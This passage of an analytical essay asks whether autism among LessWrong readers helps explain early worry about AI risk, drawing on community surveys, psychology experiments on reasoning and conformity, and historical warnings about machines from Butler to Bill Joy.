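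Roko tried to measure the bias by asking people who had seen the first post but ignored the poll to go back and take it, and another 186 did. *Aspergers Survey Re-results* reports that 7.5 percent of all 268 people had a diagnosis and 28 percent scored 32 or more. About 16 of the 186 must therefore have had a diagnosis, a slightly higher rate than in the first group. Roko had expected the scores to fall and concluded that the bias probably wasn't large.

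The reader who had done the calculation explained why that conclusion doesn't follow. Both groups had chosen to open a post about Asperger's, and they differed only in what they did after that. If most of the selection happened when people decided whether to open the post, the two groups would look alike even though both were unrepresentative. The reader guessed that the average AQ would be about 21 in a sample of people who didn't know what the survey was about.

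### The census and Alexander's readers

The 2012 census came closer to that, because it was a general survey in which the AQ was one item among many. The average score was 24.1, about halfway between Roko's result and the reader's guess. Half the scores fell between 17 and 30, so at least a quarter of those who took the test scored close to or below 16.4, the average its developers found among people without autism.

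However, only 367 of the 1,195 respondents gave a score. This may have brought back some of the earlier bias, because people who already wondered whether they were autistic had more reason to take another test.

In 2014 the census organisers asked about diagnoses instead. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 98 of the 1,503 respondents (6.5 percent) had a formal diagnosis on the autism spectrum and 168 (11.2 percent) had diagnosed themselves. Another 1,143 said no, and 94 gave no answer. Autism was not the reason people took the census, so the 6.5 percent is better evidence than Roko's 7.5 percent, though the two figures are close.

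The largest survey covers readers of Alexander's blog rather than members of LessWrong. In 2020 about 4 percent of its 8,043 respondents had a formal diagnosis of autism. The share was 6 percent among those under 30 and 8 percent among those under 20. People don't grow out of autism, so the shares most likely differ because doctors now diagnose it more readily in children. Alexander compared these figures with the 2.5 percent of American children who had a diagnosis, and estimated that his readers were two to three times as likely to be autistic as Americans in general.

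More recent figures are harder to find. Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2024* and *ACX Survey Results 2025* link to the survey answers, but neither post gives an autism rate. The LessWrong census may not provide one either. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) divides the planned questions into sixteen sections, none of them for mental health, though a question about autism could have gone under another heading.

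### Other young men who like numbers

Men, young people and people in technical jobs are all more likely than average to have an autism diagnosis, so the general adult population is the wrong comparison group. The table divides the 8 percent rate among Alexander's youngest readers by four possible benchmarks.

| Comparison group | Diagnosed with autism | Alexander's readers under 20, relative to this group |
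|---|---|---|
| American children | 2.5% | 3.2 times as many |
| American boys (estimate) | 3.2% | 2.5 times as many |
| American boys from wealthy areas (upper estimate) | 6.3% | 1.3 times as many |
| Irish males aged 15 to 24 | 7.7% | About the same |

The last benchmark comes from *Autism and Other Neurodiversities*, a 2025 health survey by Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). People aged 15 to 19 in 2020 were 20 to 24 in 2025, so the Irish group includes people born in the same years as most of Alexander's youngest readers. The survey also found that 4.5 percent of Irish females of that age had an autism diagnosis. The estimate for American boys assumes the same ratio between the sexes. The estimate for wealthy areas doubles that figure, because a study Alexander cites found that children in wealthy neighbourhoods were up to twice as likely as poorer children to get a diagnosis.

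None of the benchmarks is ideal. Ireland may diagnose autism more readily than the United States, and the Irish respondents had five more years to get a diagnosis. Alexander found no significant effect of childhood social class among his own readers, which counts against fully adjusting for wealth. The 2014 LessWrong figure is harder to explain away than Alexander's. The average respondent that year was nearly 28 and had grown up when diagnosis was rarer, but 6.5 percent of respondents already had a diagnosis.

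Autism rates differ by occupation as well as by age and sex. *Mathematical Talent is Linked to Autism* reports a survey of 378 mathematics undergraduates at Cambridge and 414 students of other subjects there. Seven of the mathematicians (1.85 percent) had a diagnosed autism spectrum condition, compared with one of the other students (0.24 percent). After allowing for sex and for the rate in the general population, the researchers estimated that autism was three to seven times as common among the mathematicians. This estimate is rough because there were so few cases. One more diagnosis among the other students would have halved the raw ratio.

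More than half of Alexander's respondents worked in programming, engineering, mathematics or physics. If half of a group has three times the usual rate of autism and the other half has the usual rate, the rate for the whole group is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times the usual rate

which is the lower end of Alexander's estimate. An interest in technical subjects could therefore account for much of the excess among his readers, provided that programmers and engineers resemble mathematicians in this respect.

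AQ scores suggest that they do. Roko took several of the averages below from Wikipedia's account of how researchers tried out the test at Cambridge. The two groups of patients whom clinicians had assessed come from a study of 100 people with suspected Asperger's, which one of Roko's readers found.

| Group | Average AQ |
|---|---|
| The test's control group | 16.4 |
| Cambridge computer science students | 21.4 |
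| Cambridge mathematics students | 21.8 |
| 16 winners of the British Mathematical Olympiad | 24 |
| LessWrong census, 2012 (367 people) | 24.1 |
| 27 people assessed for Asperger's who turned out not to have it | 26.2 |
| Roko's first 82 respondents | 27 |
| 73 people assessed for Asperger's who did have it | 36.6 |

The 2012 respondents scored 7.7 points above the control group but only 2.3 points above the mathematics students, so comparing them with people who study mathematics at a selective university removes about 70 percent of the gap. The rest could be due to who took the test. If the 828 respondents who gave no score would have averaged 20.8, the average for the whole census would have been the same as the mathematics students'. That would mean people who skip an autism test score three points lower than people who take it, which isn't far-fetched.

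People who join a high-IQ society and answer its surveys may also tend to report many medical conditions. In a health questionnaire, 3,715 members of American Mensa, one such society, reported unusually high rates of autism, mood disorders, allergies, asthma and autoimmune disease. Very intelligent people may really suffer more from all of these, but healthy members also had less reason to fill in the form.

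### What the AQ and self-diagnosis measure

People who take the AQ say whether they definitely or slightly agree or disagree with each of 50 statements. Every answer in the autistic direction scores one point, so someone who gives 32 slight answers in that direction gets the same score as someone who gives 32 definite ones. One statement is "I find numbers fascinating". Agreement with it may well be associated with autism, but a reader of Roko's post pointed out that it is surely associated even more closely with liking mathematics. The reader guessed that such statements account for two or three points of the gap between mathematical people and everyone else.

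If that is roughly right, the test exaggerates how autistic LessWrong's members are compared with the general public. The comparison with mathematics students is less distorted, because those students presumably like numbers at least as much as LessWrong's members do.

Roko replied that high scorers at Cambridge had often met the criteria for Asperger's. Researchers interviewed 11 students who had scored 32 or more, and judged that seven met the criteria. They gave no formal diagnosis because the condition wasn't causing the students any distress. Roko applied the same proportion to the 26 percent of poll respondents with high scores, and estimated that 16 percent might meet the criteria. Interviews with 11 students who had agreed to take part are weak evidence for that estimate, but they are a reminder that counts of formal diagnoses can miss people who are managing well.

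People are also unreliable judges of themselves. One LessWrong member scored 37, then had a friend answer the test as the friend thought the member would, which gave a score of 27. A score of 37 is typical of people diagnosed with autism, while 27 is typical of people whom clinicians have assessed but not diagnosed. Another member scored 19 and thought the result would have been much higher a few years earlier, before months of studying and practising social skills.

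Severity is especially hard to judge. In Roko's first poll, 48 percent of respondents ticked a criterion that begins "Severe impairment in reciprocal social interaction". A reader warned that people often misjudge such wording. Many people, the reader explained, would agree that they often feel happy and then sad a short time later because they were fine yesterday and are a bit low today, whereas a friend with bipolar disorder had worked 20 hours a day one week and attempted suicide the next.

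More recent research supports the warning. The *‘survey’ directory* on the website of Gwern, an independent writer, lists a 2025 study titled *Phenotypic Divergence between Individuals With Self-Reported Autistic Traits and Clinically Ascertained Autism*. As its title indicates, people who report many autistic traits differ from people whose autism clinicians have confirmed. A high average AQ on LessWrong is therefore stronger evidence about how members describe themselves than about how many of them are autistic.

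The same caution applies to the 168 people who diagnosed themselves in 2014. People who had diagnosed themselves also outnumbered those with a formal diagnosis for depression and anxiety, and the organisers joked about how many there were. The same pattern appears outside LessWrong. In YouGov's *Neurodivergence*, 7 percent of respondents had a diagnosis of ADHD and 13 percent thought they had it without one. For obsessive-compulsive disorder the figures were 6 and 14 percent. Some self-diagnosed people are no doubt right, particularly adults who grew up before doctors looked for autism in talkative children with good marks.

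Even answers about formal diagnoses contain mistakes. In the 2020 survey, Alexander asked parents how many of their children had an autism diagnosis, and they reported 71. When he asked how severe the children's autism was, parents described 144 cases. He called the extra ones "phantom children" and couldn't explain them. Some parents probably included children they only suspected of being autistic, and some may have misread the question. A few careless answers can noticeably inflate a figure as low as 4 percent, though they make little difference to the figure for something common.

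### Do autistic members worry more about AI?

The published results of the 2014 census don't show whether autistic members worried more about AI risk than other members did. The organisers listed more than a hundred correlations, but none involved autism.

The totals do set a limit. In 2014, 244 people chose unfriendly AI as the likeliest disaster, and 98 people reported a formal diagnosis of autism. Even if every one of the 98 had chosen AI,

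244 − 98 = 146

people, or 60 percent of those who chose it, would have reported no diagnosis. Most members who considered AI the likeliest disaster therefore got there without a diagnosis of autism, or at least without reporting one. Counting the self-diagnosed removes the limit, because 98 + 168 = 266, which is more than 244. In principle, everyone who chose AI could then have been autistic by one definition or the other.

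Neither extreme is plausible. If autism made no difference, about 16 of the 98 would have chosen AI, the same proportion as in the whole census. If autistic members were instead three times as likely as the others to choose it, that would be a very strong effect.

| Who counts as autistic | Number | Share choosing AI: autistic / others | Extra choices of AI due to autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal diagnosis only | 98 | 43% / 14% | 28 of 244 (12%) |
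| Formal or self-diagnosis | 266 | 36% / 12% | 64 of 244 (26%) |

The last column shows how many fewer people would have chosen AI if autistic members had been no more likely to choose it than everyone else. Autism can't explain most of the community's worry unless its effect is very large or a great many members are autistic without knowing it. Autism could still have mattered more among the founders.

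The nearest thing to a direct comparison concerns Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful AI. In 2016 the organiser of the LessWrong census asked whether people had ever felt anxious about it. About a fifth said they had, though hardly any of them had worried for longer than a day. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious, but anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chance much more, and some of the autistic respondents presumably had one of those as well. Fearing the Basilisk is also different from believing that AI may cause extinction, although the two may be related. People who had worried about the Basilisk were twice as likely to have donated to MIRI, and the organiser guessed that anyone capable of worrying about it probably worries about AI risk in general.

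A proper test would now be fairly easy. The questions in *2022 ACX Survey Results*, Alexander's survey of that year, covered both autism and the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, and 7,341 people responded. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two answers. If 5 percent of respondents had a diagnosis, and the standard deviation of the estimates (a measure of how widely they vary) was 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between autistic readers and the rest would be

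2 × 20 × √(1/367 + 1/6,974) ≈ 2 percentage points

so even a modest effect would probably show up. Respondents also reported how long they had been reading the blog and whether they identified with LessWrong, so an analyst could allow for their exposure to the community's arguments.

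## Laboratory studies of autism, reasoning and social pressure

Without survey results on whether autistic members worry more about AI, the case for autism as a cause of the early worry depends mostly on laboratory research on autistic people in general. Proponents usually assume that autistic people reason more consistently, care less how they look to others, conform less and judge actions more by their results. Psychologists have tested each assumption, often with only 15 to 30 autistic volunteers, and several early findings shrank or disappeared when other researchers tried to replicate them.

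### Gains, losses and decoys

In 2008 De Martino, Harrison and colleagues, in *Explaining enhanced logical consistency during decision making in autism*, reported that autistic people are less susceptible to the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. In the task, a person receives £50, for example, but can't simply keep it. They can take a sure amount or gamble, with a 40 percent chance of keeping all the money and a 60 percent chance of losing it. The sure option sometimes reads "keep £20" and sometimes "lose £30", which come to the same thing. On average the gamble is also worth

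0.4 × £50 = £20

so a consistent person would gamble equally often under either wording. Most people gamble more when the sure option mentions a loss.

*Enhanced Rationality & Behavioral Invariance in Autism*, a conference presentation by Harrison, De Martino and colleagues (2008), compared 14 autistic people with 15 others. The wording of a choice had much less effect on the autistic group. Skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, differed between gains and losses in the comparison group but not in the autistic group. The researchers concluded that autistic people leave the emotional context out of such decisions, and suspected that the same insensitivity contributes to their social difficulties.

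Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016), in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, repeated the task with 20 autistic adults and 20 others. The autistic group again showed a smaller framing effect, but it did show one, and the gap between the groups was much narrower than before. Psychologists often express such a gap as d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the wording sways a random non-autistic participant more than a random autistic one is

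Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Shah and colleagues give d as 3.62 for the 2008 study, which makes the chance 99.5 percent. Their own result was 0.80, which makes it 71 percent, compared with 50 percent if autism made no difference. The effect may well be real, but a great many autistic people are more easily swayed by wording than a great many others.

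Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021), in *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, collected similar findings on other biases. People who have paid for two trips and can take only one tend to cancel the cheaper one, even if neither ticket is refundable, whereas autistic people are about equally likely to cancel either. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, offered people two products along with a third, less desirable one. Changing the third product often changed people's preference between the other two, but less often among autistic people. People in the general population with many autistic traits showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

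The review also covers a common mistake about probability. Told that Jerry is hard-working, sits at a desk, makes telephone calls and owns stocks, many people think he is more likely to be both a broker and a plumber than to be a plumber, which is impossible. Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in arguments based on films. Autistic people made it less often, but when neither job in the pair fitted the description, they overrated the combination as much as everyone else did. They seem to have been less distracted by a vivid description, but no better at probability.

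The most recent evidence in favour comes from an experiment that rival researchers designed together after publicly committing to opposite predictions. Bar-Ilan University's *Your Brain Is Probably Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2026) describes the task, in which people chose between abstract shapes to win rewards. Only the shape affected the reward, but many participants who won after choosing the shape on the left became more likely to choose the left again. According to Ben-Artzi and colleagues, who ran the study, people who reported an autism diagnosis did this substantially less. The university adds that such strict filtering may be a disadvantage when the rules change or when faint, indirect signals matter. In 2000, people trying to foresee superhuman AI had little evidence beyond such signals.

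### Questions with right answers

Psychologists use questions like the following to measure whether people stop to check their first thought. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum*, an early study with 17 autistic participants, concluded that autistic people check their first thought more often than non-autistic people do, and the 2021 review treated this as part of their enhanced rationality.

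Taylor, Farmer and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism*, tested the idea on 1,192 people over four studies. The most important one compared 200 adults who had a clinical diagnosis with 200 others of similar age, sex and general cognitive ability. They answered seven numerical questions and ten verbal ones, such as: Mary's father has five daughters, and four of them are Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, so what is the fifth one's name? (It's Mary.)

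On average, the autistic group got 0.16 more of the numerical questions right and 0.49 fewer of the verbal ones, and both differences could easily be chance. The numerical results were about seven times as probable if the groups didn't differ as if they did, and the verbal results were about two and a half times as probable. In one of the other studies, people with more autistic traits got slightly more numerical answers right, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, sex and general cognitive ability.

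Careful reasoning among LessWrong's autistic members may likewise come from general ability rather than from autism.

The autistic participants did rate their own intuition lower than the others did, by about 8 points on a scale from 20 to 100. Taylor and colleagues suggest that some of them had absorbed the stereotype of autistic people as logical, and that the questionnaire partly measures social confidence, since one item is about trusting one's first feelings about other people. A website meant to make people more rational might well attract readers who see themselves as unintuitive, whether or not they reason better than others.

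Other studies have conflicting results. *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum* compared 74 young autistic people with 132 others and found that the autistic group gave more reflective answers. Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, predicted the same result for 24 autistic adults and 24 others but found nearly the opposite. The typical autistic participant gave the tempting wrong answer to four of the seven questions, compared with two for the typical participant in the other group.

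Bastan and colleagues also describe two contradictory studies of how much evidence people want before they decide. Participants saw beads drawn from one of two jars and had to work out which jar they came from. In one study, autistic adolescents asked for more beads than others did. In the other, autistic adults decided after a single bead in half the trials, which nobody in the comparison group did. Because these results conflict, the study of 400 people, which found no advantage, deserves the most weight.

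### Why a framing task can't predict belief in an argument

The results of the framing studies and the bat-and-ball studies are compatible because the tasks measure different things. Taylor and colleagues point out that people choose the option they prefer in a framing task, but have to work out an answer to the bat-and-ball question. Someone with strong, fixed preferences will choose consistently without reasoning any better. This fits the 2008 team's data, in which participants' resistance to framing did not correlate with their scores on bat-and-ball-type questions.

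Judging an argument about AI requires a different skill from resisting framing. Suppose a researcher tells some people that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and tells others that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving it. People who are immune to framing will react the same way to both statements, but they may all be terrified or all be unconcerned. The example also supplies the 10 percent, just as the framing task supplies every probability and sum of money. Somebody reading Yudkowsky in 2001 had no such figure, and had to decide whether to believe several unfamiliar claims about machines that didn't exist.

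Research on how people respond to bad news is slightly more relevant. In some experiments, people estimate their chances of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, learn the true rates and then estimate again. Most people adjust their estimates more when the truth is better than they expected, but Rozenkrantz and colleagues cite a study in which autistic people adjusted equally in both directions. Someone who adjusts this way might accept an alarming forecast more readily. But the experimenter vouches for the rates in these experiments, and almost nobody with authority would vouch for the forecast about AI in the early 2000s.

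One theory of autism would predict a real openness to strange arguments. The review's preferred explanation of enhanced rationality is that autistic people rely less on context and prior knowledge and more on the details in front of them. Take again a strange claim that starts with odds of 1 to 99, and an argument that ought to multiply them by 10, which makes the claim 9 percent likely. Someone who gives their prior knowledge only half its proper weight would in effect start from the square root of those odds:

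√(1/99) × 10 ≈ 1

That makes the claim as likely to be true as false. Such a person would have taken AI risk seriously early, but would also have taken seriously the false theory that Venus used to be a comet.

However, *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components* tested 126 people on sorting tilted visual patterns and found that autistic participants used prior information just as others did. Such a task can't rule out a difference in how people weigh arguments. The same emphasis on detail could also work against taking ideas seriously. According to the theory, autistic people are less inclined to combine information into a whole. If so, they would be more likely than others to believe that machines will outthink people without ever connecting that belief to their own plans.

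### Giving while someone watches

People tend to be more generous when somebody is watching. In 2011 Keise Izuma and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations to charity, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. The non-autistic adults gave more when observed, but the autistic adults did not.

*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) found something similar in a study of flattery in children. The children rated some pictures, then rated one again in front of an experimenter who said she had drawn it. The comparison children raised their ratings, but the autistic children didn't.

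These results could mean that autistic people don't mind what others think, or that they don't notice when others are judging them. In 2013 Eilidh Cage and colleagues concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputation but are less inclined to. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* reports that autistic children playing a sharing game gave fewer points to a stranger when somebody watched. But when the researchers made it obvious that reputation was at stake, some of the autistic children acted to protect their reputations, and the autistic group as a whole did not differ from the comparison group.

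Someone who doesn't care about ridicule can keep making an unpopular argument about AI for years, while someone who fails to see the ridicule coming may get hurt the first time and stop. *Audience effects*, a review of this research, adds that around 30 percent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to an audience, especially a hostile one.

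### Lines, words, T-shirts and dots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, reports an average error rate of 36.8 percent among Asch's 123 subjects and 25 percent in a review of 44 close repetitions. If autistic people resist this pressure, they might also have resisted the influence of the calm AI researchers around them, as a student might have ignored the others in the smoke-filled room.

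*Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* (Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments and adds two new ones. The word-memory study in the table is *Social Conformity in Autism*.

| Task | Autistic / comparison group | Conformity in the autistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Judging lines (adults) | 8 / 17 | Half conformed at least once, against all of the others |
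| Judging lines (children) | 15 / 15 | Lower |
| Remembering words (adults) | 22 / 22 | About the same |
| Rating T-shirts (adults) | 30 / 30 | About the same |
| Estimating dots (adults) | 30 / 30 | Lower |

Kobayashi and colleagues found that autistic people conformed to the crowd's taste in T-shirts as much as non-autistic people did, but conformed less to its estimate of the number of dots. They had expected the reverse. They reasoned that people follow the crowd on T-shirts to be accepted and on dots to be right, so autistic people, who supposedly care less about acceptance, should have conformed less on the T-shirts.

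The T-shirt result counts against the idea that autism removes the wish to fit in, although seeing strangers' ratings on a screen is a much milder pressure than being laughed at by colleagues. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* (2021), autistic adults were also as likely as others to pick up someone else's preference between money now and money later. If autistic people absorb other people's views about as readily as anyone does, autistic newcomers to LessWrong probably absorbed its worry about AI the same way everyone else did. That favours the founder effect over autism as an explanation for most members.

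The difference on the dot-estimation task came from nine of the 30 autistic participants, who never changed an estimate in 100 trials. The other 21 behaved much like the comparison group. The crowd's figure was always within 20 of the true number, so by ignoring it the nine made larger errors and earned less money.

We can learn little about founders from an average over 30 people, since a movement needs only a few founders. Somebody like those nine could have gone on believing that AI was dangerous while every professor disagreed, but would have held on just as firmly if the professors had been right. The researchers noticed the group of nine only after looking at the data, so the finding needs independent replication before it can support much of a theory.

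### Hiding autism

Research on camouflaging gives a very different impression from the studies of donations and flattery, because many autistic people say they hide their autistic traits or imitate others to avoid being judged badly. In *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies*, Nel, Spedding and Malcolm-Smith (2025) used accounts from 2,669 autistic adults to identify six types of strategy, and found that imitation was an important way of developing them.

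*Autistic Traits and Camouflaging* (Greig, Coundouris and Henry, 2026) combined 50 studies with a total of 16,895 participants. People with more autistic traits camouflaged more, among both men and women. The simple theory that autistic people don't care how others see them would predict the opposite.

The measurements are unreliable, though. Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley (2026), in *Camouflaging and autism*, reviewed 389 studies and found that researchers defined camouflaging inconsistently and that the questionnaires may also pick up other behaviour. Someone with social anxiety might score high without hiding any autistic traits. Still, thousands of people have described making an effort to avoid disapproval, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people are generally indifferent to it.

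Camouflaging also depends on the audience, so a person who hides an interest in superhuman machines at the office may write about it constantly on a mailing list like SL4.

### Killing one person to save five

Roko's suggestion that people with Asperger's are more likely to be consequentialists has some indirect support. According to the 2021 review, autistic people judging an action give more weight to what the person did and what resulted, and less to what the person intended. Their choices also differ in a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split ten coins and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many people turn down two or three coins because the unfairness angers them. Autistic players are about twice as likely to accept, which leaves them better off.

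Moral dilemmas test the idea more directly. They typically ask whether to kill one person to save five, and consequentialists usually say yes. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) gave autistic adults emotionally upsetting dilemmas of this kind. The participants showed a normal pattern of answers, but closer analysis found two tendencies that cancelled each other out.

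One came from alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common among autistic people, but about 10 percent of the population have it without any psychiatric or neurological condition. Participants with more alexithymia were more willing to harm one person for the greater good, because they felt less concern for the victim. Those with more autistic traits were less willing, because the situation distressed them more. The autistic participants also used their reasoning skills to stick rigidly to rules against doing harm, which is closer to deontology than to consequentialism.

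*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) had already found the same link between alexithymia and willingness to sacrifice one person to save others. People who noticed that autistic acquaintances were unusually ready to make such trade-offs may therefore have been noticing their alexithymia. But alexithymia doesn't always affect autistic people's judgments. In *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) asked people how acceptable it was to make various upsetting statements. Alexithymia made non-autistic participants' answers more unusual but had no such effect on autistic participants, apparently because they weren't relying on their emotions to begin with.

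Bastan and colleagues asked autistic people and a comparison group which of two children was better or worse. The two groups were about as likely as each other to judge by the children's behaviour rather than their character. With 24 participants per group, the study could detect only a large difference.

Even a clear link between autism and these answers would do little to explain concern about AI risk. The dilemmas measure whether somebody is willing to harm a person for the sake of others, and giving money to the Singularity Institute harmed nobody. The consequentialism in Bostrom's argument is concern for enormous numbers of people one will never meet. The closest experiment is *Reduced social preferences in autism*, a study of charitable giving. Autistic adults gave unusually little to charities that help people, compared with those for animals, the environment or mental health. They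 also gave about the same small amount to each charity for people, however it was described.

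## Comparisons with other groups and with the 2020 pandemic

Long before the rationalist community existed, several people warned that machines might replace humanity. Their cases show what it took to have the idea without the community's influence. Other people had most of the five traits and heard the argument early, but weren't worried. The 2020 pandemic offers a different comparison because the outcome of that danger is now known.

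### Warnings from 1863 to 1998

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, applied the new theory of evolution to engines and watches in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He argued that people were breeding machines by keeping the useful ones, and that the machines would eventually surpass them. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought humans might live comfortably, since machines would need people to repair them and help them reproduce. He ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, humanity was already enslaved. The letter, which Butler signed "Cellarius", is at least half a joke.

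George Eliot went further in a chapter of her last book, which *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints in full. Her narrator watches a machine at the Bank of England weigh coins and imagines later machines that reason, repair themselves and multiply. Natural selection then drives people out, leaving a planet of busy machines with no consciousness. A friend angrily asks whose premises these are. The narrator answers, "Nobody really holds them", and says they are as far from real belief as walking on one's head for a show is from running from an explosion. Eliot noticed the danger and described it in public, but her narrator does not really believe in it.

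In the comments below the chapter, LessWrong users argued about what such early anticipation means. One thought that if people could make the core argument in the nineteenth century, the modern worry must depend mainly on a philosophical attitude to artificial minds, not on technical knowledge of today's AI. Another answered that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't make the Wright brothers' reasons less technical. The first user replied that it takes little evidence to call a disaster possible and much more to call it likely. That distinction also matters for the traits, because Butler and Eliot concluded that disaster was possible by reading about evolution and looking at machinery, with hardly any science fiction to draw on and no calculation of expected value.

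The computer pioneer Alan Turing took the possibility more literally. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, he predicted that machines that could learn would overtake people fairly quickly. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He seemed more amused than alarmed, and he died three years later. In 2003 two psychiatrists, Henry O'Connell and Michael Fitzgerald, argued that Turing had met the criteria for Asperger's syndrome. But they had to work from biographies, and people who already think of Turing as an eccentric genius can easily find evidence for the diagnosis.

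Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the first warning that closely resembles the modern argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat its designer, who therefore no longer fully understood or controlled its play. Wiener argued that the ability to switch such a machine off is no protection, because it works much faster than people do and they may not learn that they should switch it off until it is too late.

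Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he realises that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He wrote that people had therefore better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. This is most of what Yudkowsky says he understood in 2002. Wiener reached this conclusion by watching a real program learn, and he illustrated it with fairy tales about wishes that go wrong.

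Wiener complained that the public "pooh-poohed" such dangers because it assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program and had the most direct experience of the machine, made almost exactly that objection in the same journal a few months later. Neither man had any obvious reason to be embarrassed about his position.

I. J. Good, the mathematician who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, was optimistic at the time. His paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a short biography for an award that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". Good thought competition between countries made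 it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the award ceremony, and Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died.

Like Yudkowsky, I. J. Good went from enthusiasm about AI to fear of it. But he did so in his eighties, told almost nobody, and thought the outcome he feared was unavoidable, so he had no reason to start an institute.

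### Bill Joy

The best comparison with Yudkowsky is Bill Joy, a programmer and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. Self-replication alarmed him most, because a bomb explodes once, but a robot or an engineered organism that can copy itself may become millions. Small groups might also be able to make one without rare materials or large factories.

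Joy's article appeared three months before the Singularity Institute opened. Joy, a famous technologist, was publicly expressing fear of intelligent machines while Yudkowsky was still raising money to create them.

Joy resembled the rationalists in several ways. He describes himself as a boy with few close friends who was "awash in ideas", and he loved Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and *Star Trek*. But the fiction hadn't made him worry about intelligent robots, which he thought of as science fiction. He later asked himself why the destructive ones he had seen on television hadn't bothered him sooner. He changed his mind in 1998, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him in a hotel bar that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil was enthusiastic about them, but after reading a draft of Kurzweil's book, Joy decided that Kurzweil must be understating the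 danger.

Joy then tried the argument on his friends. He showed them a passage from Kurzweil's book about people drifting into complete dependence on machines, and waited for them to find out that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He also consulted Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Other people told Joy that none of this was new. Hillis had considered the same future and didn't mind it, and the others seem to have thought that knowing about a danger was much the same as dealing with it, so their replies don't sound like fear of ridicule.

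The article got attention but didn't lead to a lasting organisation. Karin (2000), a supercomputing director, noted the "buzz" around it that summer, along with a CNN segment and forums at the Aspen Institute. Critics answered quickly. Brown and Duguid compared the warning to predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

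One reason is probably that governments and large companies would have had to carry out most of what Joy proposed, and an individual reader could do very little. He wanted "relinquishment" of the most dangerous research, inspections like those for biological weapons, an ethical oath for scientists, and international meetings modelled on the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, asked for modest donations and a few researchers, and it already had both when Yudkowsky changed its purpose.

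Joy also stopped. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said he had written two manuscripts for a follow-up book. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second contained prescriptions that didn't satisfy him, and he was holding it back because "you don't get two shots at something like this". He doubted that a proper discussion would happen before a really big accident. Yudkowsky published one unfinished solution after another, disowned several of them and kept writing. This persistence was one of the clearest differences between the two men in 2003, though it isn't on the usual list of traits.

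### Extropians who weren't persuaded

The Extropians read science fiction, discussed cryonics and ignored public opinion, yet they were among the first to attack Joy. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website within weeks of his article, accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking and called relinquishment unrealistic. The reply doesn't prove that Extropians saw no risk, since someone can accept that a technology is dangerous and still think a ban would make things worse. But it does show that people with a strong taste for strange ideas could respond to a warning about human extinction mainly by criticizing the person who gave it.

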